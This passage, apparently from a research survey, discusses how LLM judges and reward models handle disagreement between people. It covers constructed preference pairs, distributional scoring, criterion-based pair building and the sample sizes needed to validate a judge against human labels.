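| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

By the time the gap reaches 2, the model describes these readers' preferences worse than if it gave A and B equal probability, although its loss on the constructed label has fallen by four-fifths. If the construction happens to favour B, training pushes the model just as hard toward the minority's choice.

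A judge that only names a winner has no score gap, but it learns to pick A every time. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal a problem, because always picking A agrees with 60% of these readers, and no other single verdict would agree with more.

Tuning a chat model on the scores magnifies the gap, as it does with tied answers. If A and B start out equally likely and 1/β = 5, the correct gap of 0.41 makes A 7.6 times as likely as B, and a gap of 2 makes A about 22,000 times as likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing under strong tuning "preference collapse". Using human vote shares therefore only reduces the problem.

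*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses a similar example of a 60/40 split between people who prefer direct answers and people who prefer answers with caveats. It also points out that one user can be in the minority on several preferences at once. If people split 60/40 on length, formality and caution, and the three preferences are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

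### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such splits are in two datasets of real requests. Four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five people rated each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The paper counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some people strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

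The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
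| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough because the samples were small, but errors, the kind of difference that corruption creates, account for a minority of the disagreements. Length is the most common cause. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long and the other 53. Weak-model sampling often favours the longer answer by accident.

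Some of the disagreement could be chance, since the same person may choose differently on another day. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated judgments can help distinguish ambiguous pairs from pairs on which people consistently differ.

A single vote per pair can't show whether preferences differ between people, and even two votes per group may mislead. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the votes of two crowdworkers and two experts on each MultiPref pair. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could explain this without any difference between experts and the public. If everyone came from one population that split 80/20 on every pair, the two groups would name opposite winners on 11% of such pairs.

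The direction of judges' mistakes is better evidence of a real difference. Jha tested three general chat models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The cause is unclear, but whether a judge "agrees with people" depends partly on which people supplied the labels.

Jha also found that the two groups' majority verdicts differed about as often when the models behind the responses were far apart in quality (51% of pairs) as when they were close (48%). These figures depend on how the analysis breaks ties within a group, but they suggest that a developer can't avoid disagreement just by pairing a much stronger model with a much weaker one.

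### Verdicts on divided pairs

A judge could in principle detect that readers will disagree and report it, but the judges and reward models in *Diverging Preferences* mostly did not. One reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. When some people strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for an agreed winner. The researchers also gave a general chat model the judging prompt from Arena-Hard. The table shows how often it named a winner.

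| How people had judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner as often when people disagreed strongly as when they agreed. The researchers argue that it should call divided pairs ties. That is debatable, because a tie implies that the user loses nothing by getting one answer instead of the other, and a user who wanted the religious reply does lose something by getting the secular one. A verdict that reports the split would be more informative than a winner or a tie.

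On divided pairs, when one response refused a request and the other complied, the judge preferred the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, it usually favoured refusals that urged the user to seek professional help (77%), and even those that criticised the user's request or values (65%). It favoured refusals that plainly stated the model couldn't comply only 22% of the time.

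On unclear prompts, responses that asked the user what they meant also scored lower, averaging 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several readings. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model judge, a model asked for clarification in six cases and lost five. In all 21 disputes over whether to refuse, the judge preferred the response that complied. The samples are small, but a model that refuses risky requests or asks about unclear ones, as its developer intended, would score lower for doing so.

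Training judges on problems with a single right answer could make them worse at predicting disagreement between people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the share of people who would choose each label, using HelpSteer2 preferences and four datasets on hate speech and emotion. It compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models but trained on problems with one correct answer. On random samples, where people mostly agreed, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to people's actual choices in 62% of comparisons. On items where at least a third of people had disagreed with the majority, they were closer in only 18%.

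Ordinary chat models usually predicted these splits better when they reasoned first, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. J1's training resembles that of the reasoning models because it rewards one verdict per pair, so it may have made J1 worse at recognising divided pairs. The two kinds of reasoning model differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Scores that show a spread

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of likely scores, usually described by an average and a variance, to represent both how good people think the response is and how much they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* models the difference between two responses' scores as a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The table shows what the curve predicts for two pairs in which response A scores 0.5 higher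 on average.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly prefer B | Slightly prefer B | Tie | Slightly prefer A | Strongly prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 31% |

Almost nobody minds getting A in the first pair, but nearly a third of people would prefer B in the second. A 0.5 difference between two single scores can't distinguish these cases.

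The researchers trained this distributional model on every person's vote, then tested whether it could pick out pairs on which people strongly disagreed. They used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random pair people disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while the distributional model scored 0.62 and 0.58. A variant that predicted the share of people giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which still means ranking the wrong pair higher about a third of the time. The best gain on each dataset was about 0.16, with little change in how well the models predicted individual choices.

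Accounting for ties and strength of preference improved predictions of individual choices. On MultiPref, the new distributional model was correct 66% of the time, compared with 53% for an earlier kind that learns only from which response won.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone also can't determine the scale of the average scores or their standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per response are enough to determine the scale, one for whether the response clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people think a response clears the first while 16% think it clears the second. Its average must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is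 still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, because more people place the response above the high bar and more place it below the low bar.

In their experiments, models produced these extra labels. For a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, the labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Accuracy on PPE's human votes didn't improve. The ordinary reward model scored 59.3%, and two of the new versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%. Some of the RewardBench gain may reflect the labelling models' ability to judge quality.

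The same experiments show that discarding vote shares makes predictions worse. Fang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on the share of people who chose each response and another on the majority's choice alone. They compared predicted probabilities with PPE's votes using the Brier score, the average squared error, on which a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236, while the one trained on majority choices was so overconfident that it scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%. Constructed labels also record only which response is better, and they aren't based on a majority vote.

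Another approach is to train several reward models that can rank the same answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires the share of reward models that score A higher to match the share of people who prefer A, so in the 60/40 example, six out of ten models would score A higher. A developer can then tune one chat model for each reward model and let users pick one, or show them several answers. But the developer can't tell from the vote shares which views are held by the same people. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 60% prefer informal ones, the share who prefer both could be anything from 20% to 60%, and different sets of reward models would match the vote shares equally well.

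Researchers have also applied this idea to judges. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains a judge to match the distribution of people's ratings instead of a single label. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the judge's weights unchanged and learn a small correction to its internal state from individual ratings. On 14 benchmarks, this cut the average distance between a Qwen judge's ratings and people's from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.83 is the maximum. A simpler method that only adjusted the judge's output achieved most of this improvement, reaching 0.377. Steering also raised the judge's correlation with people's average ratings from 0.449 to 0.579.

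All of these methods start from several people's judgments of the same response or pair. A developer without such judgments could poll several models instead, but models that nearly all lean toward secular and self-expressive answers would probably understate how many people prefer other answers.

### Choosing one standard on purpose

Some developers would reply that a judge doesn't have to represent everyone. A bank may want short, formal answers, and a company may want its model to refuse whenever a reasonable person would object. *Diverging Preferences* acknowledges that even developers who care about differing views often enforce one consistent policy like this. If the developer has decided that the shorter answer is better, labels that always favor it are correct by definition, regardless of the 40% who prefer the longer one. Labels on constructed pairs would also follow the developer's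 rule more consistently than labels from a group of annotators.

Matching every taste also has drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers, and *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) notes that separate judges for different tastes are harder to govern. One standard may also disappoint fewer people than a 60/40 vote suggests. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, choosing a single target can hide other acceptable answers, so some of the people who voted for B would have been content with A.

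This is a sound defence of constructed pairs when the developer has chosen the standard. It doesn't cover a preference for long answers that nobody chose and that came from the larger model's habits. A deliberate standard also has to settle trade-offs, and a list of criteria usually doesn't. For example, "Be concise and thorough" gives a judge no way to decide between the two answers about the necklace.

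*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why trade-offs between qualities matter, since judges that mostly agree about the qualities of two responses can still prefer different ones. In the study, 21 general chat models judged 50,013 pairs overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute, a figure that excludes two judges that often answered by position. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, disagreeing about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the other plan more insightful.

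The researchers then kept each judge's attribute verdicts unchanged and fitted new weights to labels that reflected a chosen standard. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. One dataset with obvious style differences inflated the gain, which was 4.0 points without it. With 256 labels from each dataset, new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges compared. When the researchers used all the labels, fine-tuning worked better for three of the four.

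A developer with a definite standard may therefore need only a few hundred labels, if whoever sets the standard uses it to label pairs where the attributes conflict.

Weights can't correct wrong verdicts on individual attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. Corruption is well suited to teaching judges to assess those last two attributes. A developer could therefore use constructed pairs to improve a judge's ability to detect errors, and a small set of human labels to decide how much each error counts against the answer's other qualities.

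## Building pairs for the missing qualities

A developer can often determine which of two good answers is better by stating what the user wants. Without more information, nobody can reliably say whether a formal or a chatty explanation of compound interest is better. If the user asks for something to read to a class of ten-year-olds, the chatty one is better, and that label is nearly as reliable as one that marks a wrong sum as worse than a correct one. A written criterion, such as "the reply should not lecture the user", can also determine the label. This is the best argument against the view that constructed pairs can't cover tone, taste or caution, because generators can write both versions of most such answers.

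Two-sided refusal pairs already use this idea, since the request determines whether the refusal or the answer is preferred. Researchers have extended it by revising one response, flipping one criterion, and writing prompts to fit existing responses. Zangooei and colleagues trained judges on such pairs. The other evidence is indirect and comes from a tuned chat model and from tests of existing reward models and chat models.

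### Revising one response

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). CLAIR has a stronger model slightly improve an ordinary answer, then uses the revision as the better response and the original as the worse one. Corruption instead produces the worse response by damaging a good answer.

The researchers first had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, answer 32,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then reasoned about how to improve each answer and rewrote it to be "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", copying every part it didn't correct. In one example, it changed a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and mostly kept the outline. The researchers discarded revisions in the wrong format and those that changed the length too much, usually a sign that GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task.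 About 29,000 pairs of original and revised answers remained.

They built three other datasets from the same prompts for comparison. The table shows how many points each added to Llama's starting score of 41.45 on MixEval-Hard, a test of questions with known answers. Each gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, so all are somewhat inflated.

| How the pairs were built | Word overlap between the responses | Best gain, any training method | Best gain with DPO |
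|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | +7.65 | +0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two Llama answers | 39% | +4.65 | +4.00 |
| Existing labelled answers from other models | 18% | +2.70 | +1.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer, always labelled better | 24% | +2.45 | −5.00 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better response in both the revised pairs and the pairs with a new answer, so its general ability can't explain why the results differed. The pairs with a new answer are a form of weak-model sampling. Every training method that compared the two responses in those pairs lowered the score, and only plain imitation of GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised it. Keeping most of the text the same in the revised pairs evidently helped.

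But the size of the benefit depends on the training method. CLAIR's large gain came from a method designed by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues that explicitly raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. With DPO, the revised pairs did worse than pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo only picked a winner. This may matter less for a judge, which doesn't have to learn to write responses.

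The results also can't show whether models learned anything about being engaging from the pairs. MixEval-Hard tests factual knowledge and reasoning, and about half the gain came from trivia questions. On the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, training on the pairs with a picked winner raised the length-adjusted win rate by up to 7.6 points, and training on the revised pairs raised it by up to 5.1.

A developer could replace "more engaging" with an instruction about tone, such as "acknowledge what the user has lost, in one sentence". For the woman whose folder holds her late husband's voice messages, that changes little text and probably improves the answer. Other improvements need more rewriting, and turning a legal definition into something a teenager would read can change nearly every word. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note a trade-off between how much a revision changes and how much quality it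 adds. The revising model also has to identify what would make the answer better, whereas a model that corrupts an answer only has to introduce a flaw.

### Flipping one criterion

Counterfactual pairwise augmentation (CPA), a method from Zangooei and colleagues, trains a judge to decide whether a single response meets one criterion, such as containing no criminal content.

CPA starts with items that each contain a prompt, a response and a label showing whether the response meets the criterion. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response to the same prompt that should get the opposite label. A separate reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, then compares the two responses in both orders, and CPA keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed limit. The check is independent of the judge being trained, but both DeepSeek models come from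 the same company and may miss the same errors.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria. The table gives macro-F1 scores (out of 100), which combine how well a judge identifies responses that meet the criterion with how well it identifies those that don't.

| Criterion | Before training | Pairs only | Labelled items only | Items and pairs (CPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
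| AI-ness | 64.0 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Criminality | 67.5 | 68.3 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Safety leakage | 76.4 | 79.7 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 71.6 | 70.4 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 81.6 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 75.9 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

Adding the pairs to the labelled items raised the average from 87.9 to 90.4, with gains on every criterion. The gain on safety leakage (harmful or offensive content) was no larger than the variation between test runs. Each judge was trained only once, so the reported variation doesn't include differences between training runs. The improvement may also come from the additional training, because the combined data had nearly twice as many examples as the labelled items alone.

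The pairs alone raised the average by only 1.4 points. This is partly because the test had judges assess single responses. As Zangooei and colleagues point out, a judge can learn which of two responses is more criminal without learning where to draw the line for a single response. They didn't test how well the judges compared two responses, so the judges may have learned more from the pairs than these scores show. Even so, most of the improvement came from the labelled items, which a developer without human labels might not have.

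AI-ness (whether a response reads as if an AI wrote it) is the criterion nearest to tone. Its instructions mention hedging, stock phrases, personal voice and tidy closings. The pairs raised its score by 3.2 points, but that score was still the lowest of the six by a wide margin. The judge almost solved hallucination, helped by a source text it could check each response against.

The AI-ness labels come from a vote of five leading models on how each response reads, so 74.2 measures agreement with those models and may not match human judgments. Current models failed to reproduce the vote from the written instructions. GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.1, while a judge that gave every response the same verdict would score 33.3. The instructions evidently don't describe the standard behind the labels. Qwen3-8B came closer to that standard after training on labelled items, much as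 the models in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments learned preferences that written principles had missed.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the AI-ness pairs. The sizes of the training sets imply that DeepSeek-R1 accepted about 99% of them, the highest rate for any criterion, compared with 85% for correctness. This is probably because a model can easily rewrite a response to be blatantly more or less robotic, and another model can easily detect the change. Most responses a judge assesses in use are less blatant, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean the judge will handle them well.

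The example pair in the paper shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The prompt asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response explains that the target must be within ten feet and not looking, which sounds like the rules of a game. The new response begins "I cannot and will not provide instructions", adds that pickpocketing is illegal and harmful, and offers advice on protecting belongings. The safety label changes as intended, but so do the tone, the amount of moral criticism and the willingness to answer. A judge could learn from this pair that a stern refusal is the safe choice, even though the refusal is less helpful if the user was asking about a game.

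### Writing the prompt to fit the response

Zhou and Li (2026) wrote the responses in *RMGAP* before the final prompts. They wanted to test whether reward models can adapt to different users, but a developer could build training pairs the same way.

Each style profile had five dimensions, with five levels each: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For every starting prompt, a program chose four profiles at least eight levels apart in total, and models from a pool of seven wrote a response in each style. Repeated sampling from one model often produces too little variety. Assigning styles guarantees variety, as does asking a model for several diverse replies at once.

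A model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each. The prompt described a situation in which that response would be the best choice, without naming the response's style. For a question about armed robbery, the terse and formal response got a prompt from someone preparing documents for a criminal case. The long and casual one got a prompt about explaining the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop. With two paraphrases of each prompt, each of the 1,097 sets has twelve prompts.

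This design prevents a reward model from scoring well by always favoring one style. The formal response should beat the casual one for the lawyer's prompt and lose to it for the workshop prompt, so a reward model that always prefers longer or more formal answers gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. Its accuracy is 50% on pairs and 25% when picking the best of four. Under weak-model sampling, the same preference can predict most of the labels.

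| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

Among the 24 setups that Zhou and Li tested, the Skywork reward model had the highest accuracy on pairs, and Qwen3-235B had the highest when picking the best of four. Both scores are well above chance but leave a lot of room for improvement. The two chat models often changed their rankings when only the wording of the prompt changed, so many of their verdicts seem to depend on phrasing.

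Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels, which Zhou and Li constructed. Two models reviewed every response and prompt, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the sets by hand. They don't report how often people choose the intended response, so nobody knows the highest score a careful reader could reach. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the two reviewers, yet it ranked the intended response first less than half the time when tested. A model may more easily agree that a prompt fits a response when it is told which response the prompt was written for.

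Zhou and Li didn't train a judge on these pairs, but a small calculation suggests what one would learn. Let h be 1 for a formal response and 0 for a casual one, and let z be 1 if the prompt calls for formality and −1 if it calls for the opposite. Suppose the judge's score is

ah + bzh

where a is a general liking for formality and b measures how far the judge follows the prompt. For the lawyer, the formal response leads by a + b, which has to be positive. For the workshop, it leads by a − b, which has to be negative. The judge gets both right only if b is larger than the size of a, and every training pair pushes b upward. The two kinds of pair push a in opposite directions, which draws it toward zero. If a starts at 0.5 and b at 0, one training step of size 1 on one pair of each kind raises b to 1 and cuts a to about 0.26.

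That judge becomes good at following hints about style. When the prompt gives no hint, z is 0 and the formal response leads only by a, so the judge has almost no preference between the two responses. That is correct for some requests, but a seed model may have a sensible default, such as a plain and fairly formal answer to a tax question, and training on these pairs would weaken it. To keep the default, a developer has to decide what it should be and add pairs that show it.

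RMGAP also doesn't cover all the qualities at issue here. Warmth isn't one of its dimensions, and its safety prompts are all harmless. Zhou and Li removed every set that contained a standard refusal, so the test can't show whether a reward model recognises the right amount of caution. All the prompts and responses come from models, and real users may express their wishes less clearly.

### A user's own criteria

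People often don't state what they want, so a judge has to infer it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs built around what individual users wanted from an answer. The questions cover art, lifestyle and society, and each comes from an existing dataset with a list of points that matter to the person who asked. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed those points and another designed to avoid them.

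Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The better answers averaged at least 4.84 for meeting the user's criteria, and the worse ones about 1.5. Both scored well on general quality, but the annotators rated the worse answers slightly less helpful (4.30 to 4.55, against 4.89 to 4.97). These ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' description of the pairs as differing only in personal preference.

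Gemini 3 Flash, the best model without access to the user's criteria, scored between 72% and 76% across the three subject areas. With the user's criteria and history, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. It had also written the answers, which may have made its own handling of the criteria easy to recognise. Still, the size of the gap suggests that judges can apply a personal criterion much better than they can guess it.

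Giving reward models the user's past questions didn't close the gap and usually made them less accurate. Using a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria worked better. It did at least as well as using no history, and often better. Training such a model requires examples of what users wanted, and Ma and colleagues trained theirs on criteria from the existing dataset.

They also checked whether the two kinds of answer differ in style. One simple classifier used only the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "of", and another used only features such as length, sentence length and punctuation. Both picked the better answers with 61% to 65% accuracy. When another model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the reward models weren't relying on exact wording.

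Style therefore can't explain scores near 99%, but it does carry some information. By the formula for predicting a label from one stylistic habit, a feature that appears in 70% of the better answers and 40% of the worse ones would give 65% accuracy. That is a minor flaw in a test but matters more in training data, because a judge could learn the habit along with the criterion. RMGAP avoids this by making each response the better answer for one prompt and the worse one for the others. A developer could do the same with users by pairing two people who want opposite things from an answer.

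### Bad answers that go wrong unnoticed

All these methods assume that the model writing the responses does what the developer asked. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case where it didn't and none of the usual robustness checks found the fault.

Ballı tested how well judges recognise answers that are faithful to a text. DeepSeek wrote a faithful and an unfaithful answer for each Turkish passage, but the program mistakenly limited these answers to five tokens, a limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts. This left no usable wrong answers. Of the unfaithful answers, 81% were the cut-off start of a conversational phrase such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments.

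The results nevertheless looked like a real discovery. A judge called GLM chose correctly about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English, and the gap appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's training, then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM's accuracy rose to 100% because the limit had not affected Gemini's answers, but the result seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular. Reading the items by hand finally exposed the fault, and after Ballı raised the limit, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's answers too.

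A similar fault in training data could be even harder to spot. If the rejected response were a fragment, the label would be correct, because a fragment is worse than a complete answer, and a model checking the pair would approve it. The judge would learn to reject fragments but would learn nothing about the intended quality. Pairs for tone could fail in the same way if the model told to remove the warmth also dropped the last two steps of the instructions.

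Simple edits made by a program are easier to check. Ballı had a program change the first number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately skip the other 20. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 missing edits without a model or a human reader. The same comparison works for a few changes of tone, such as deleting a fixed sympathetic opening. It can confirm that the opening is gone, but not that the user is worse off without it.

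For responses written by a model, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 in full for each generator, language and prompt template before calculating any results. The number needed to see at least one fault with confidence C, when a share p of the items is faulty, is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, someone must read 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. At a 5% fault rate, someone who read only 20 would miss the fault about a third of the time. Reading works best for obvious faults. Ballı's study covers questions with a faithful and an unfaithful answer. It does not show how such faults affect pairs with no reference answer, which include most pairs about tone.

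### Choosing the criterion, its weight and when it applies

Stating a criterion makes the label more reliable, but someone still has to decide that the criterion is a good one. A judge trained on "the reply should not lecture the user" can learn to spot lecturing without any human comparing responses. But the pairs are built on the developer's assumption about whether a user who asks about drinking before driving should get a lecture. Models can suggest criteria, but GPT-4.1 rarely suggested any about tone when it refined rubrics using great answers.

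One decision can label thousands of pairs, which is much cheaper than asking people to compare each one. The developer can also inspect and change the decision. This method works best when the criterion alone determines which response is better.

Often several criteria apply, and pairs that differ in only one don't show how to weigh them against each other. The learned weights can then depend on how many pairs there are for each criterion. In the weighted-sum model, if both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, one pass through 1,000 pairs that differ only in correctness and 100 that differ only in warmth gives weights of about 4.6 and 2.2. The judge then treats correctness as about twice as important as warmth, although the developer may have built more correctness pairs only because they were easier to make. To set the balance deliberately, the developer still needs labelled pairs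 in which the criteria conflict.

Deciding when a criterion applies is even harder to automate. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes one attempt, in which a model writes prompts for which a given criterion might matter and a range of models answer them. Two judges then score every response, one with the criterion and one without it. The method uses these scores to drop prompts for which the criterion makes little difference, and to favour pairs in which the criterion explains why one response wins. This should remove many pairs in which warmth is irrelevant. But a model decides whether the criterion matters, so if it overvalues sympathy, it will keep prompts from people who only wanted instructions.

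*RightDiff* (2026) tackles the related problem that a model often makes up criteria to defend the response it already prefers. A teacher model first lists the differences between two responses without judging them. It then writes the criteria without seeing the responses, and applies them only once they are final. This should give a judge better reasons to learn from, but the method still starts from pairs that people have compared, and it discards every example where the teacher disagrees with their verdict.

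## Testing which verdicts a judge can be trusted with

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 88% of 1,000 test pairs. In 100 of these pairs, the responses differ mainly in tone, and the judge agrees with people on 52% of them, barely better than chance. It agrees on 92% of the other 900. A second judge that agreed on 88% of both kinds of pair would have the same overall score. Raising the first judge's score on tone from 52% to 88% would raise its overall score by less than four points.

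A developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on each quality separately to find such a gap. Most researchers skip even the overall comparison. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge checked it against people.

The evidence on how to test a judge is indirect, because it comes from general chat models and from judges trained on labels from people or stronger models. Nobody seems to have run all of the steps on a judge trained only on constructed pairs.

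### Matched pairs and human labels

The developer first writes the quality as a question, such as "Which reply shows the better amount of sympathy for this user?" Asking which reply is warmer would not test this, because a judge can detect warmth without knowing how much of it a user wants.

The next step is to collect pairs that differ in this quality and match in everything else. For tone, a person can edit one reply without changing the facts or steps. Sampling both replies from one model also keeps the style fairly consistent. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, sampled several answers to each hard question from GPT-4o and kept the questions that had both a right and a wrong answer. They warn that such pairs may be unusually hard to judge for the model that wrote them.

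The better reply should have more of the tested quality, such as warmth, in half the pairs and less in the other half, so that a judge that always picks the warmer reply scores 50%. A simple classifier that sees only length and punctuation should also score about 50%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy separately, and compares preference models with the majority view of three people on each.

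At least three people then label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict, and they may call a tie. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, go further and let raters mark every option they find reasonable. In their case study, people had to label each online comment as "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say", so nobody recorded how many who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic".

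If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges at deciding which comments to suppress, and matched people's decisions on 61% of them. If 30% would have, Sonnet matched 55% and Mistral Small matched 84%. Sonnet gets the higher score on the usual agreement measure in both cases.

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. One rating did as well as three when the options covered every view a rater might hold, which is a good reason to include a tie among the options.

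The developer runs the judge on each pair twice, once in each order. Tan and colleagues count a verdict as correct if the judge picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time scores 25% and one that always picks the first response scores 0%, so a score means little unless the developer also states the rule. For pairs that people call ties, the useful figure is how often the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

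Finally, the developer gives the seed model the same pairs and prompt. If the judge scores 76% on tone and the seed model scores 75%, the judge's skill at tone probably came from the seed, and a developer who repeats the training on a different seed may lose it.

### How many pairs

If a judge's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and keeping it to five points then requires

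n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Testing a judge on about 97 pairs gives a margin of error of ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a score of 52% from 75% but not from 60%. Reducing the margin to three points takes 1,068 pairs.

These totals include only pairs with a clear winner. If people call 15% of pairs ties, the developer has to start with about 453 pairs. At three labels per pair, that is 1,359 labels, or roughly 45 hours of work at two minutes per label. The developer also learns less from several pairs built on one prompt than from the same number built on separate prompts.

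Comparing a judge with its seed is more precise because both judge the same pairs. Suppose that out of 385 pairs, only the judge is right on 50 and only the seed is right on 27. The judge leads by 23 pairs, or 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. With a separate set of 385 pairs for each model, the margin of error could be as wide as 7 points.

### Reading a score against human agreement

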